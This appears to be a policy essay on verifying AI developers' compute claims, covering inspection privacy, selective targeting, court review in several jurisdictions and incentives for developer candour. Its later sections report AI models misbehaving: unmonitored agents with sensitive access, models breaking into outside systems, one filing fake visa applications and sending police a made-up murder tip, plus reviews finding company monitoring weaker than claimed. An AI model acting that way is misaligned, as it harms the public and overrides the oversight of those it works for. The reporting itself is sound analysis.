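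Large clusters produce many innocent irregularities that inspectors could ask about. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model that hardware fails unexpectedly about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the cluster in the example would have about 4,300 failures in 90 days, and many of them could leave a gap or a repeated stretch in the records.

When a check fails, finding out why usually requires someone to look at the records that the system was meant to keep private. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for re-running randomly chosen parts of a training run, offers no privacy for the developer's data during a dispute. So a promise that inspectors will see only a verdict may not hold if the check fails.

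The two sides can limit the damage by agreeing in advance what happens if a check fails. Running the segment again in the same sealed room would take little effort and would resolve a failure caused by a fault in the inspector's equipment. If the error occurred during the original training, a rerun wouldn't help, and the next step could be to test the neighbouring segments. A human reviewer could open the records only after a pattern of failures. Each step would need a deadline, because a developer that was cheating would welcome a long procedure.

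### What a verdict leaves out

An inspector who receives only a pass or fail verdict will miss anything the program wasn't written to check. A program that adds up FLOP would report a pass even if the job logs showed intruders copying the weights. If the total narrowly exceeded the threshold because of repeated calculations, the inspector would see only "fail" and wouldn't know why.

The rules may also turn out to require the wrong measurement. Cankaya doubts that total compute is enough to show whether a developer is following an agreement, and wants evidence that could identify each piece of work. Because the developer has committed to its records, inspectors could return to them later with better software and new questions, which would recover some of the lost context. But the developer would have to keep a complete record of its research for years, during which a hacker could steal it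 or another agency could demand it. A law could set a date for destroying the records and require a new decision before inspectors ask a question that the original inspection didn't cover.

### Why minimization doesn't prevent selective targeting

Collecting less data reduces what inspectors can leak or pass on, but officials still choose whom to inspect and how often. Suppose that Alder, the government's friend in the earlier example, and Birch, its critic, are both honest and face the same low-disclosure check. An official could order 300 checks of Alder and 3,000 of Birch. If each check has a 1 in 30,000 chance of a false alarm, Alder has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm and Birch has nearly a 10% chance. The official could therefore make a deeper investigation of Birch about ten times as likely without seeing a secret or falsifying a result.

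Hardware that protects secrets could give officials more power. Petrie and colleagues note that their sealed processors could also require a licence before a chip performs certain work, and that whoever issues the licences could in effect switch the chip off by refusing to renew one. They suggest always allowing a basic set of safe uses, or requiring several governments to approve a licence. A developer that fears political retaliation might prefer to let an inspector read its logs than to install hardware that officials could use to stop its business.

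Fixed settings would remove some of this discretion. The inspecting body could publish the number of checks, the numerical difference it accepts and the procedure after a failure, and apply them to every developer above the threshold. It could also use the shared random draw to choose which developers to inspect each year. Officials would still have to judge whether a failure was a technical fault or cheating. If the inspecting body kept only verdicts, Birch would have few records to show that officials had given Alder the benefit of the doubt.

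## Judicial review of inspections

A judge can sometimes stop an official from singling out a critic for inspection, which firewalls and data minimization can't do. A judge may also limit what the inspectors take. In the United States, judges can help a developer most if it goes to court before inspectors enter a building, less once an agency is demanding records, and least after a secret has got out.

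### Before inspectors enter

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to look around Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a warrant, and the inspector didn't have one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner could refuse entry without a warrant.

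An inspector's warrant is easier to get than a police warrant. The agency doesn't have to suspect the firm of anything, as long as it shows a judge that it chose the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A random draw among all developers above 10²⁵ FLOP should qualify. If annoyance led an official to pick Birch, the government critic in the earlier example, the official would have to find a neutral plan that included it. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

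None of this matters if the developer consents to the inspection, as most businesses do. A developer that joins the US government's voluntary testing scheme couldn't object to the lack of a warrant unless the testers went beyond what it had agreed to.

The Supreme Court made an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it approved a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for that regulation to work, and the law must limit when, where and how widely inspectors can search.

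Businesses outside the exception are entitled to pre-compliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker rule on a demand before they must obey it or face punishment. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck this rule down by five votes to four because it gave owners no such chance. The requirement is easy to meet. The police could serve a subpoena without going to a judge, the hotel could ask an administrative judge to cancel it, and officers who suspected tampering could guard the records until the hearing.

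### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

AI development probably doesn't fall within the exception today. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four industries that do: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, despite a long history of licensing and hygiene rules, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. AI developers have been regulated for a much shorter time than hotels. California's SB 53 mainly requires them to publish plans and report incidents, and no federal law requires them to get a licence or admit inspectors.

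The argument from danger is stronger, because lawmakers in both parties now describe AI as a potential cause of mass deaths. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court said that an industry's age can't be the only test, because a new industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. If Congress passed a detailed licensing law for AI with regular inspections, courts might accept it fairly quickly. A law that let inspectors enter any data centre at any time for any purpose would probably still fail the third condition in *Burger*. Cloud data centres raise another problem because they also hold the files of hospitals, banks and other customers that have nothing to do with AI training.

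The mining law was a sensible compromise. Inspectors needed no warrant, but if an owner refused them entry, they couldn't force their way in and had to ask a judge for an order.

### Compute figures and encrypted content

A developer that rents chips from a cloud company has weaker protection for its usage figures than for its data. American courts generally hold that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. Lu argues that this rule may cover usage figures the cloud company already has, but not customers' encrypted content. When she wrote, no court had settled how much privacy customers can expect for encrypted files in the cloud. Some lower courts have compared encryption to a locked or opaque container, but the law professor Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting something can't by itself create a constitutional right to privacy in it.

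The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so the cloud company's role also matters. Lu draws on cases about child abuse images. US law requires online platforms to report any such images they find but not to search for them, and several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily aren't government agents. Similarly, a law could probably require cloud companies to report large training runs they already know about. If it made them open customers' files to look for dangerous models, they might become government agents, subject to the constitutional limits on searches.

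Lu also thinks that forcing a cloud company to write decryption software would probably violate its right to free speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked it another way before the judge ruled.

Lu's distinction would help an inspecting body that wants only chip-hours from a cloud company. It would help less if the body wanted them from a developer with its own data centres, because that developer hasn't shared its records with anyone. The developer could ask for pre-compliance review of a demand for even basic figures, although it would probably lose if the demand was narrow.

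### Fighting a demand for records

Agencies often demand records without visiting the site. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such a demand if the agency has authority to make it, the wording isn't too vague and the records are reasonably relevant. Job logs are clearly relevant to a developer's claim about its compute, so the developer would seldom win on these grounds. It could instead sue for retaliation, which would challenge the agency's motive.

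Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, recently did this with some success. In November 2023, it reported that the social network X had shown companies' adverts next to antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, and courts blocked both states' demands for records as probable retaliation. On 20 May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded twenty categories of records from the group, including its editorial methods, its budgets, and the data and code behind its studies of online advertising.

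In August 2025, a district judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to leave her order in place. Courts normally presume that agencies act in good faith. But the FTC hadn't said which law Media Matters might have broken, even though the statute required it to. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had promised while seeking the job to stand up to the "radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He had also hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters.

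Judge Justin Walker thought this evidence was weak. Ferguson hadn't mentioned Media Matters in the statements the court relied on, and the FTC had sent demands to sixteen other organisations in the same investigation into whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain media. Walker also listed 42 critical remarks that Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, had made about big technology companies, some of which her FTC later sued. His point applies to compute inspections, since an official who promises to check large developers and then does so may just be doing the job.

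The majority answered that the FTC hadn't shown that its other demands were as broad. Birch would likewise want to compare the agency's demands on it with those on Alder, which the government favors. A judge could make the agency produce Alder's file under a confidentiality order.

The case ended before the appeals court gave a final ruling. Dreid's *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (2026) reports that the judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer in April 2026. Soon afterwards, the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two similar groups. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency had by then settled related claims against major advertisers, so fear of losing may not have been its only reason for withdrawing them. On 4 May, Media Matters (2026) announced a binding settlement in which the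 FTC promised never to send it the same or a substantially similar demand.

The settlement gave Media Matters what it wanted but protects nobody else. A developer could cite the 2025 decision, although the judges stressed that it was preliminary and that the facts were "presumably unique". A careful official would avoid such public insults, leaving a developer with less evidence of an improper motive.

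Officials can also pressure a critic's business partners. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if true, this violated the First Amendment. MediaPost reports that Media Matters later quoted the ruling against the FTC. The same reasoning should cover an inspector who offers to ignore a gap in a cloud company's compute reports if it stops renting chips to Birch. Winning damages is harder. In 2025, an appeals court held that the New York regulator was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

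### Suing before the agency does

Many agencies can't punish a company for ignoring a demand until a court orders it to comply. Judges therefore used to tell companies to save their objections until the agency went to court. Media Matters didn't have to wait because the FTC's demand was already affecting its work. Other groups had stopped contacting it, and it had held back from reporting on some FTC decisions.

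The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) strengthened this argument. In 2023, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice, a Christian charity that opposes abortion, for 28 categories of documents, some of which would identify its donors. The attorney general said the charity had suffered no injury because no court had yet enforced the subpoena. The Court unanimously held that the charity could already sue in federal court, because the demand alone would make people who feared exposure less willing to give. It did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

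New Jersey also offered to keep the donors' names confidential. The justices said this didn't remove the injury, because donors might fear the officials themselves. A developer worried about political punishment could make the same argument about a firewall around its records, because even a firewall that kept every secret from competitors would leave the records with the officials the developer fears.

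*Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters argued the ruling supported its own case. The ruling would help an AI developer less if the dispute were only about trade secrets. A developer loses a secret when it hands over the logs, not when the demand arrives, so a court could reasonably tell it to refuse and wait for the agency to sue. The justices also left the older rule in place for federal demands that cause no immediate injury. But if inspectors asked for the names of outside researchers the developer funds, or for its messages to campaign groups, the case would look much more like First Choice's.

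### After a secret has got out

In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities received copies of disputed tapes while the church was still appealing. The government argued that this made the appeal pointless, but the Supreme Court disagreed because a judge could still order officials to return or destroy the copies, which would be at least a partial remedy.

A court could order the government to return a developer's job logs, but the order could not erase what analysts had learned from reading them or recover copies that an outsider already has. Judges therefore protect trade secrets best by acting before anyone reads the logs.

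### Review by the EU's courts

The European Commission doesn't need a judge's approval to demand records or evaluate a model under the AI Act. A developer normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a binding Commission decision. It can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase fines under the Act. Because a developer can be fined for ignoring a request for information, it has a good argument that the request is itself a binding decision, but the argument seems to be untested.

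Suing doesn't suspend the Commission's decision. The developer must separately ask the court's president for a suspension, showing that it has a plausible case and urgently needs the suspension to avoid serious, irreparable harm. Facebook partly succeeded in 2020, after the Commission demanded internal documents matching long lists of search terms. The president suspended the demand for the most sensitive personal documents until the two sides set up a virtual data room, where the company's lawyers could comment as officials chose what was relevant. The General Court rejected Facebook's main case in 2023, nearly three years after it began. A similar data room would work well for job logs.

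Antitrust rulings show how EU courts might treat an inspection of a data centre. In 2015, in a case brought by the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can inspect business premises without a warrant because courts can review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because officials had briefed the inspectors on a suspicion that the first decision didn't mention. In 2023, it annulled the decisions behind 2017 raids on French supermarket groups because the Commission hadn't properly recorded the interviews that led to them. EU judges do enforce limits on inspectors, but after a six-year wait like that one, an AI developer would be selling very different models.

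### Review in China

Chinese law lets a company ask for an official reconsideration of many decisions and then sue the agency. People sometimes win such cases against local officials. A developer is much less likely to win against a national security regulator, because the Communist Party oversees the courts and in 2017 China's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a Western idea. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes the results of data security reviews final, so if officials treated a compute inspection as such a review, the developer could not appeal.

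There is no public record of Micron challenging its 2023 ban in a Chinese court. A foreign developer might get more help from its own government, as American chip companies did in the 2025 trade talks.

### The proposed court test for blocking a model

The debate in Congress has focused on a stage after inspection, when the government wants to stop a developer from releasing or using a model. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that would give the government legal power to block or delay dangerous models. The company then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

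To suspend a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. A court order could halt one for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

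Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. This would protect a developer that had annoyed the government. Officials would have to prove their case first, whereas Anthropic had to sue after the Pentagon had already labelled it a security risk.

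Critics think the bill protects developers too much. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, partly because it sets standards for the independent evaluators who check developers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

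A House discussion draft from June also used the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, to define the risks that large developers must plan for, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene, and adds that the danger must be imminent. If inspectors found that a developer had used ten times as much compute as it declared, this would be strong evidence of deceit. But it wouldn't show imminent danger, so Commerce couldn't block the model on that evidence alone.

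Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft bill didn't include everything it wanted in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. Another bill may matter more, because sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, in September that only a Senate bill then being prepared by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027.

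A high standard of proof makes more sense for blocking a model than for checking a compute claim. Wrongly blocking a model can cost a developer a large part of its income, while an unjustified request for chip-hour records takes some staff time and reveals a modest secret. If inspectors had to prove an imminent catastrophe before seeing any records, they would rarely succeed, because they would need the records to find the evidence.

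### Delay, deference and secret evidence

Media Matters won its first order 87 days after the FTC's demand, and the settlement came after almost a year. First Choice spent more than two years establishing only that it could sue. These cases moved fairly quickly for American courts, but too slowly to protect a lead of a few months. Legal fees also hurt a small developer more than a company like Google.

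Judges often give officials more freedom when national security is involved, as the split between the two courts over Anthropic's designation showed. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin wrote that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", Mondaq reports. Other judges are more reluctant to overrule officials, partly because they can't easily tell whether a foreign spy is targeting a particular cluster. If an agency called every compute inspection a security matter, a developer would find it harder to win in court.

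The government may also show the judge evidence that the developer can't see. In a 2014 case, a Chinese-owned company called Ralls challenged an order to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but did not require the government to reveal classified material. In a compute dispute, the government's only evidence could be the classified intelligence that led inspectors to suspect a hidden training run. Lawyers with security clearances could examine it for the developer, but they might be unable to ask the company's engineers whether it made technical sense.

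### Whether review lets a developer stall

If a developer can go to court before every inspection, a dishonest one can use the delay to finish its training run, move jobs to another site or rewrite its logs. The cluster in the earlier example performed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A developer that held off inspectors for 87 days, as long as Media Matters waited for its order, could almost complete a run of that size.

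The FTC also argued that halting one demand would disrupt a larger investigation, more so if other recipients also sued. The judges rejected this argument because the agency had supported it with a single sentence and no evidence. An inspecting body could make a better case by showing how quickly a cluster can cross a threshold.

A judge can approve a surprise inspection privately, so judicial review need not give developers advance warning of a visit. The inspecting body could also require developers to make cryptographic commitments to their records from the start. A developer could then argue in court about who may read its records, but couldn't secretly rewrite them during the case. Commitments wouldn't reveal work that the developer had never recorded, so inspectors might still need to count chips or read power meters immediately.

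Courts could also work faster. A specialist judge might rule on a demand for job logs within ten days, while requests for a compute total could go ahead without a hearing unless the developer showed signs that the request was retaliatory. But ten days is long enough for the same cluster to perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold. When inspectors have good evidence of a hidden run, it would be safer to let them secure the records first and hold the hearing before anyone reads them.

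The Commission's antitrust inspectors already do something similar when a company says a document contains confidential legal advice. If the two sides can't agree, the inspectors can put a copy in a sealed envelope and leave it unread until the dispute is resolved. For compute records, the sealed copy could stay in a locked room at the developer's own site, so that hackers wouldn't have a second location to target while a judge decides.

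## Whether these fears make developers less candid

A judge can order a developer to hand over its job logs, but cannot order it to disclose a problem that nobody has thought to ask about. Candour means volunteering doubts, errors and awkward facts as well as answering questions accurately, which is all that minimal compliance requires.

Suppose a developer declares 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. If the figure is within the permitted 30% margin of error, the developer has complied. A candid developer would add that a second estimation method gave 1.1 × 10²⁵, and that it wasn't sure whether to count the compute another model used to generate some of the training text. Inspectors could spend weeks reading the logs without finding either fact.

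### When admitting an error pays

In 1994, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed when offenders will report themselves. A simple model in the same spirit says that a developer volunteers an error when

*p* × *F* > *A* + *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that inspectors find an error the developer hides, and *F* is the penalty if they do. *A* is the developer's loss from admitting the error, *q* is the chance that the admission leads to misuse (a leak, onward use or political retaliation), and *L* is the further loss if it does.

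Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the error and the penalty is $100 million. Hiding it then costs the developer $20 million on average. Admitting it costs $5 million plus a 2% chance of losing $2 billion, or $45 million on average, so the developer stays quiet. The table shows what could change that decision.

| Change | Chance of detection | Chance of misuse | Cost of hiding | Cost of admitting | Cheaper choice |
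|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | $20m | $45m | Hide |
| Better protection of findings | 20% | 0.5% | $20m | $15m | Admit |
| Better detection | 50% | 2% | $50m | $45m | Admit |
| Some of each | 30% | 1% | $30m | $25m | Admit |

If the chance of detection is 20%, the developer switches to admission once the chance of misuse falls below 0.75%. If the chance of misuse is 2%, it switches once the chance of detection passes 45%. A government that can't build a convincing firewall could get the same admission through more random checks, but it would be forcing developers to accept a risk it had failed to reduce.

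These sums slightly understate the cost of hiding an error, because inspectors who find it will also get the records behind it, and those could leak too. Counting that risk raises the cost in the first row from $20 million to $28 million, which still isn't enough.

The model works much less well when a developer only has doubts. A developer that suspects its estimate is too low has usually broken no rule, so it faces almost no penalty for silence, and better detection hardly matters. Better protection removes one reason to keep quiet, but the developer still needs an incentive to speak, such as useful advice from the inspector or a reputation for candor that earns it lighter inspections later.

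Some evidence supports both halves of the model. In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published a study of a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study wasn't an experiment, and facilities that attract enforcement may simply have more to report.

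### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up a scheme for reporting such mistakes. It soon concluded that pilots would be reluctant to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power over them, to run the scheme. NASA opened it in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

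NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. FAA rules forbid using the reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation wasn't deliberate and the pilot has a clean recent record.

NASA has received more than two million reports and gets roughly 100,000 in a normal year. These totals don't measure the share of mistakes that pilots report, or distinguish the effect of NASA's independence from that of the waived penalties. Maintaining trust also seems to take continued effort. In 2008, American Airlines and its pilots' union let a similar company programme lapse in a dispute over when the airline could discipline pilots who reported mistakes.

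For compute inspections, the most useful part of the scheme is that the people who hear admissions are separate from the people who punish. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, while a report about a fault in a 100,000-chip cluster would identify its owner almost at once. A compute version would therefore have to keep whole reports secret and publish only general lessons.

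### Banks that confide in examiners

US bank examiners talk to managers throughout the year and read loan files and internal plans. Both sides keep the results confidential, and a bank is not allowed to publish the rating it receives. Since 2006, federal law has let banks show examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else.

The D.C. Circuit reasoned in a 1992 case that bank supervision works through a continuing exchange, which requires managers to be forthcoming and examiners to be frank. Neither would speak as freely, the court said, if outsiders could demand the record. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no similar group of banks whose examinations are public.

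A 1989 change in the law allowed a partial test, because it made regulators publish their formal enforcement orders against banks, though not the conversations that led to them. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals. So publication didn't stop supervision from working. The shift towards public signals could mean that banks confided less, but regulators may also have wanted evidence that they could defend publicly.

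Companies' reactions to past breaches are more direct evidence. Some banks reportedly held back data after the OCC hack, and some rating agencies did the same after the NAIC hack. This was routine data, where a gap is easy to notice, but nobody outside the companies would have known if they had also become less willing to mention doubts.

### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

Fear of inspectors can also prevent governments from setting up inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, including visits to commercial plants that nobody had accused of a violation.

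The US drug industry's trade association opposed such routine visits, arguing that an inspector could learn valuable secrets from the equipment, microbes or production process, and that a visit could damage a company's reputation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not reliably catch cheats.

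The United States might well have refused even without the drug companies, because the Bush administration distrusted several arms control treaties and the country had secret biodefence projects to protect.

Britain and several other countries ran practice visits at drug and biotechnology plants during the 1990s and generally concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Those visits were friendly, so they couldn't fully resolve a company's worries about spies from a rival state. But American companies also had little reason to help improve the rules while they could hope to avoid inspections altogether. AI developers are in a similar position while governments are still deciding what to inspect.

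### What developers tell a private evaluator

The best evidence from AI concerns METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models and reviews what companies say about their risks. METR cannot fine anyone, so it is more like NASA in the aviation scheme than an inspecting body. Its work has covered model behaviour and the speed of research, not compute claims.

Competing developers have been willing to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. In a separate March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, METR (2026) saw five passages omitted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

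The clearest case is October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

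Anthropic's private report was also franker than the public one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public report said the gain was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR, which had access to the private report and other internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

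Outside review can also turn up errors that a company hasn't noticed and so can't disclose. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts it had missed in a search for cases of its models breaking into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), those transcripts contained a fourth incident, and the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million.

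All this fits the model, since telling METR carries less risk of punishment than telling a regulator. But Anthropic chose to let METR in, so it may be unusually open anyway. It has also made damaging admissions in public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from the August report, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this case.

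### The White House's response to an admission

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department hadn't processed any, and the model hadn't hacked anything. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model had also sent police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing in July.

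The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded the next day by telling the whole industry that reporting and fixing such incidents "is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The force said it would not tolerate delay but named no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

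Anthropic's admission did lead to the mandate, although a run of incidents at several companies had already put the government under pressure. A duty to report also makes sense when models are filing false documents with public bodies. In the model, the duty gives developers more reason to disclose incidents, but not doubts. How much more is unknown until the government sets a penalty.

Officials could discourage some reports if they count delays from the date of an incident. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, but according to the force's own statement, the company had discovered the incidents in late September. A company that finds an old incident would already be late, and may decide to say nothing. Counting from discovery would solve this if companies also had a duty to search for incidents.

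Who receives the reports may matter more. The force is led by Jay Clayton, who is also Director of National Intelligence. Its co-chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission had pursued Media Matters. Giving reports to these officials is close to the opposite of the NASA arrangement, whatever their intentions, and the government still hasn't published the terms of its testing framework. A developer could reasonably think the chance of misuse is well above zero.

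Anthropic reported the incidents even though it had sued the government over retaliation months earlier, so fear clearly didn't keep it quiet. But the State Department and the police already had the false submissions, and somebody might have traced them. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which made concealment riskier. Neither pressure would push a developer to disclose a private doubt about a compute estimate.

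A developer that discloses an incident can also describe it in a flattering way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, attributed the earlier break-ins to a misconfigured test rather than to its models' goals, then walked this back. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later agreed that it could have handled the letter better.

### Signing the EU code of practice

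In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Google's Kent Walker warned at the time that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but its main complaints were legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act, not leaks. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out the transparency chapter, which includes a standard form for reporting training compute. These refusals had limited effect on compute records because the Act requires developers to keep them anyway.

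These responses are weak evidence on candour. Google stated the fear and signed anyway, which suggests that the fear didn't prevent formal compliance. But a signature doesn't show whether a company's engineers would tell the AI Office about a figure they distrusted.

### Secrecy as an excuse

Developers benefit from sounding afraid of these risks, because such fears support the case for fewer inspections. Companies with something to hide have invoked trade secrecy before. The blood-testing start-up Theranos did so constantly. According to the journalist John Carreyrou, when a state inspector visited in 2013, the company showed her the laboratory that held ordinary commercial machines and kept her away from the one that held its own devices, which didn't work properly. A jury later convicted the company's founder of defrauding investors.

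Inspectors can test whether a developer's concern about secrecy is sincere by offering a check that protects the secret. If the developer objects to inspectors reading its job logs but accepts a check in a sealed room from which they learn only the result, the concern is probably sincere. If it rejects every method, including those it helped design, secrecy may not be its real objection. Inspectors can also ask whether the developer already gives the same figures to investors or cloud companies under weaker confidentiality terms.

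Anthropic's redactions show that a developer's motives for withholding information can be mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a good reason to hide training data or internal measurements. It is a less convincing reason to hide a doubt about whether research had doubled in speed, because a competitor could do little with that information and the public had a strong interest in knowing it.

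### What confidentiality costs the public

If developers speak freely only in private, the public has to trust the inspectors to act on what they hear. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and depositors couldn't see them. Publishing the warnings earlier might have started the run sooner, but it would also have put pressure on the bank to fix its problems and on the supervisors who had let them accumulate.

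Amodei has compared evaluators placed inside AI companies with supervisors placed inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers. Such powers are part of what makes a developer cautious, so an evaluator without them may be easier to confide in but also easier to ignore.

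METR has found a partial remedy. Its agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An inspecting body could do the same, and could release the withheld evidence once it was no longer sensitive.

### How to measure candour

Counting disclosures would be a misleading way to measure candor. A developer that reports ten errors may be careless, or it may have searched 481 million transcripts while its competitor searched none. Asking developers how afraid they are would be worse, because they know which answer serves their interests.

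A better test would compare what a developer's staff knew with what the developer volunteered. An auditor could go through internal messages after the event, list the important problems staff had identified, and check which of them the developer had raised before anyone asked. If staff had recorded 40 problems and the developer had volunteered ten, it would score 25%. The auditor would also measure the days between discovery and disclosure, and score doubts separately from errors. Staff who expected such an audit might stop writing their doubts down, so the auditor would need to interview some of them too.

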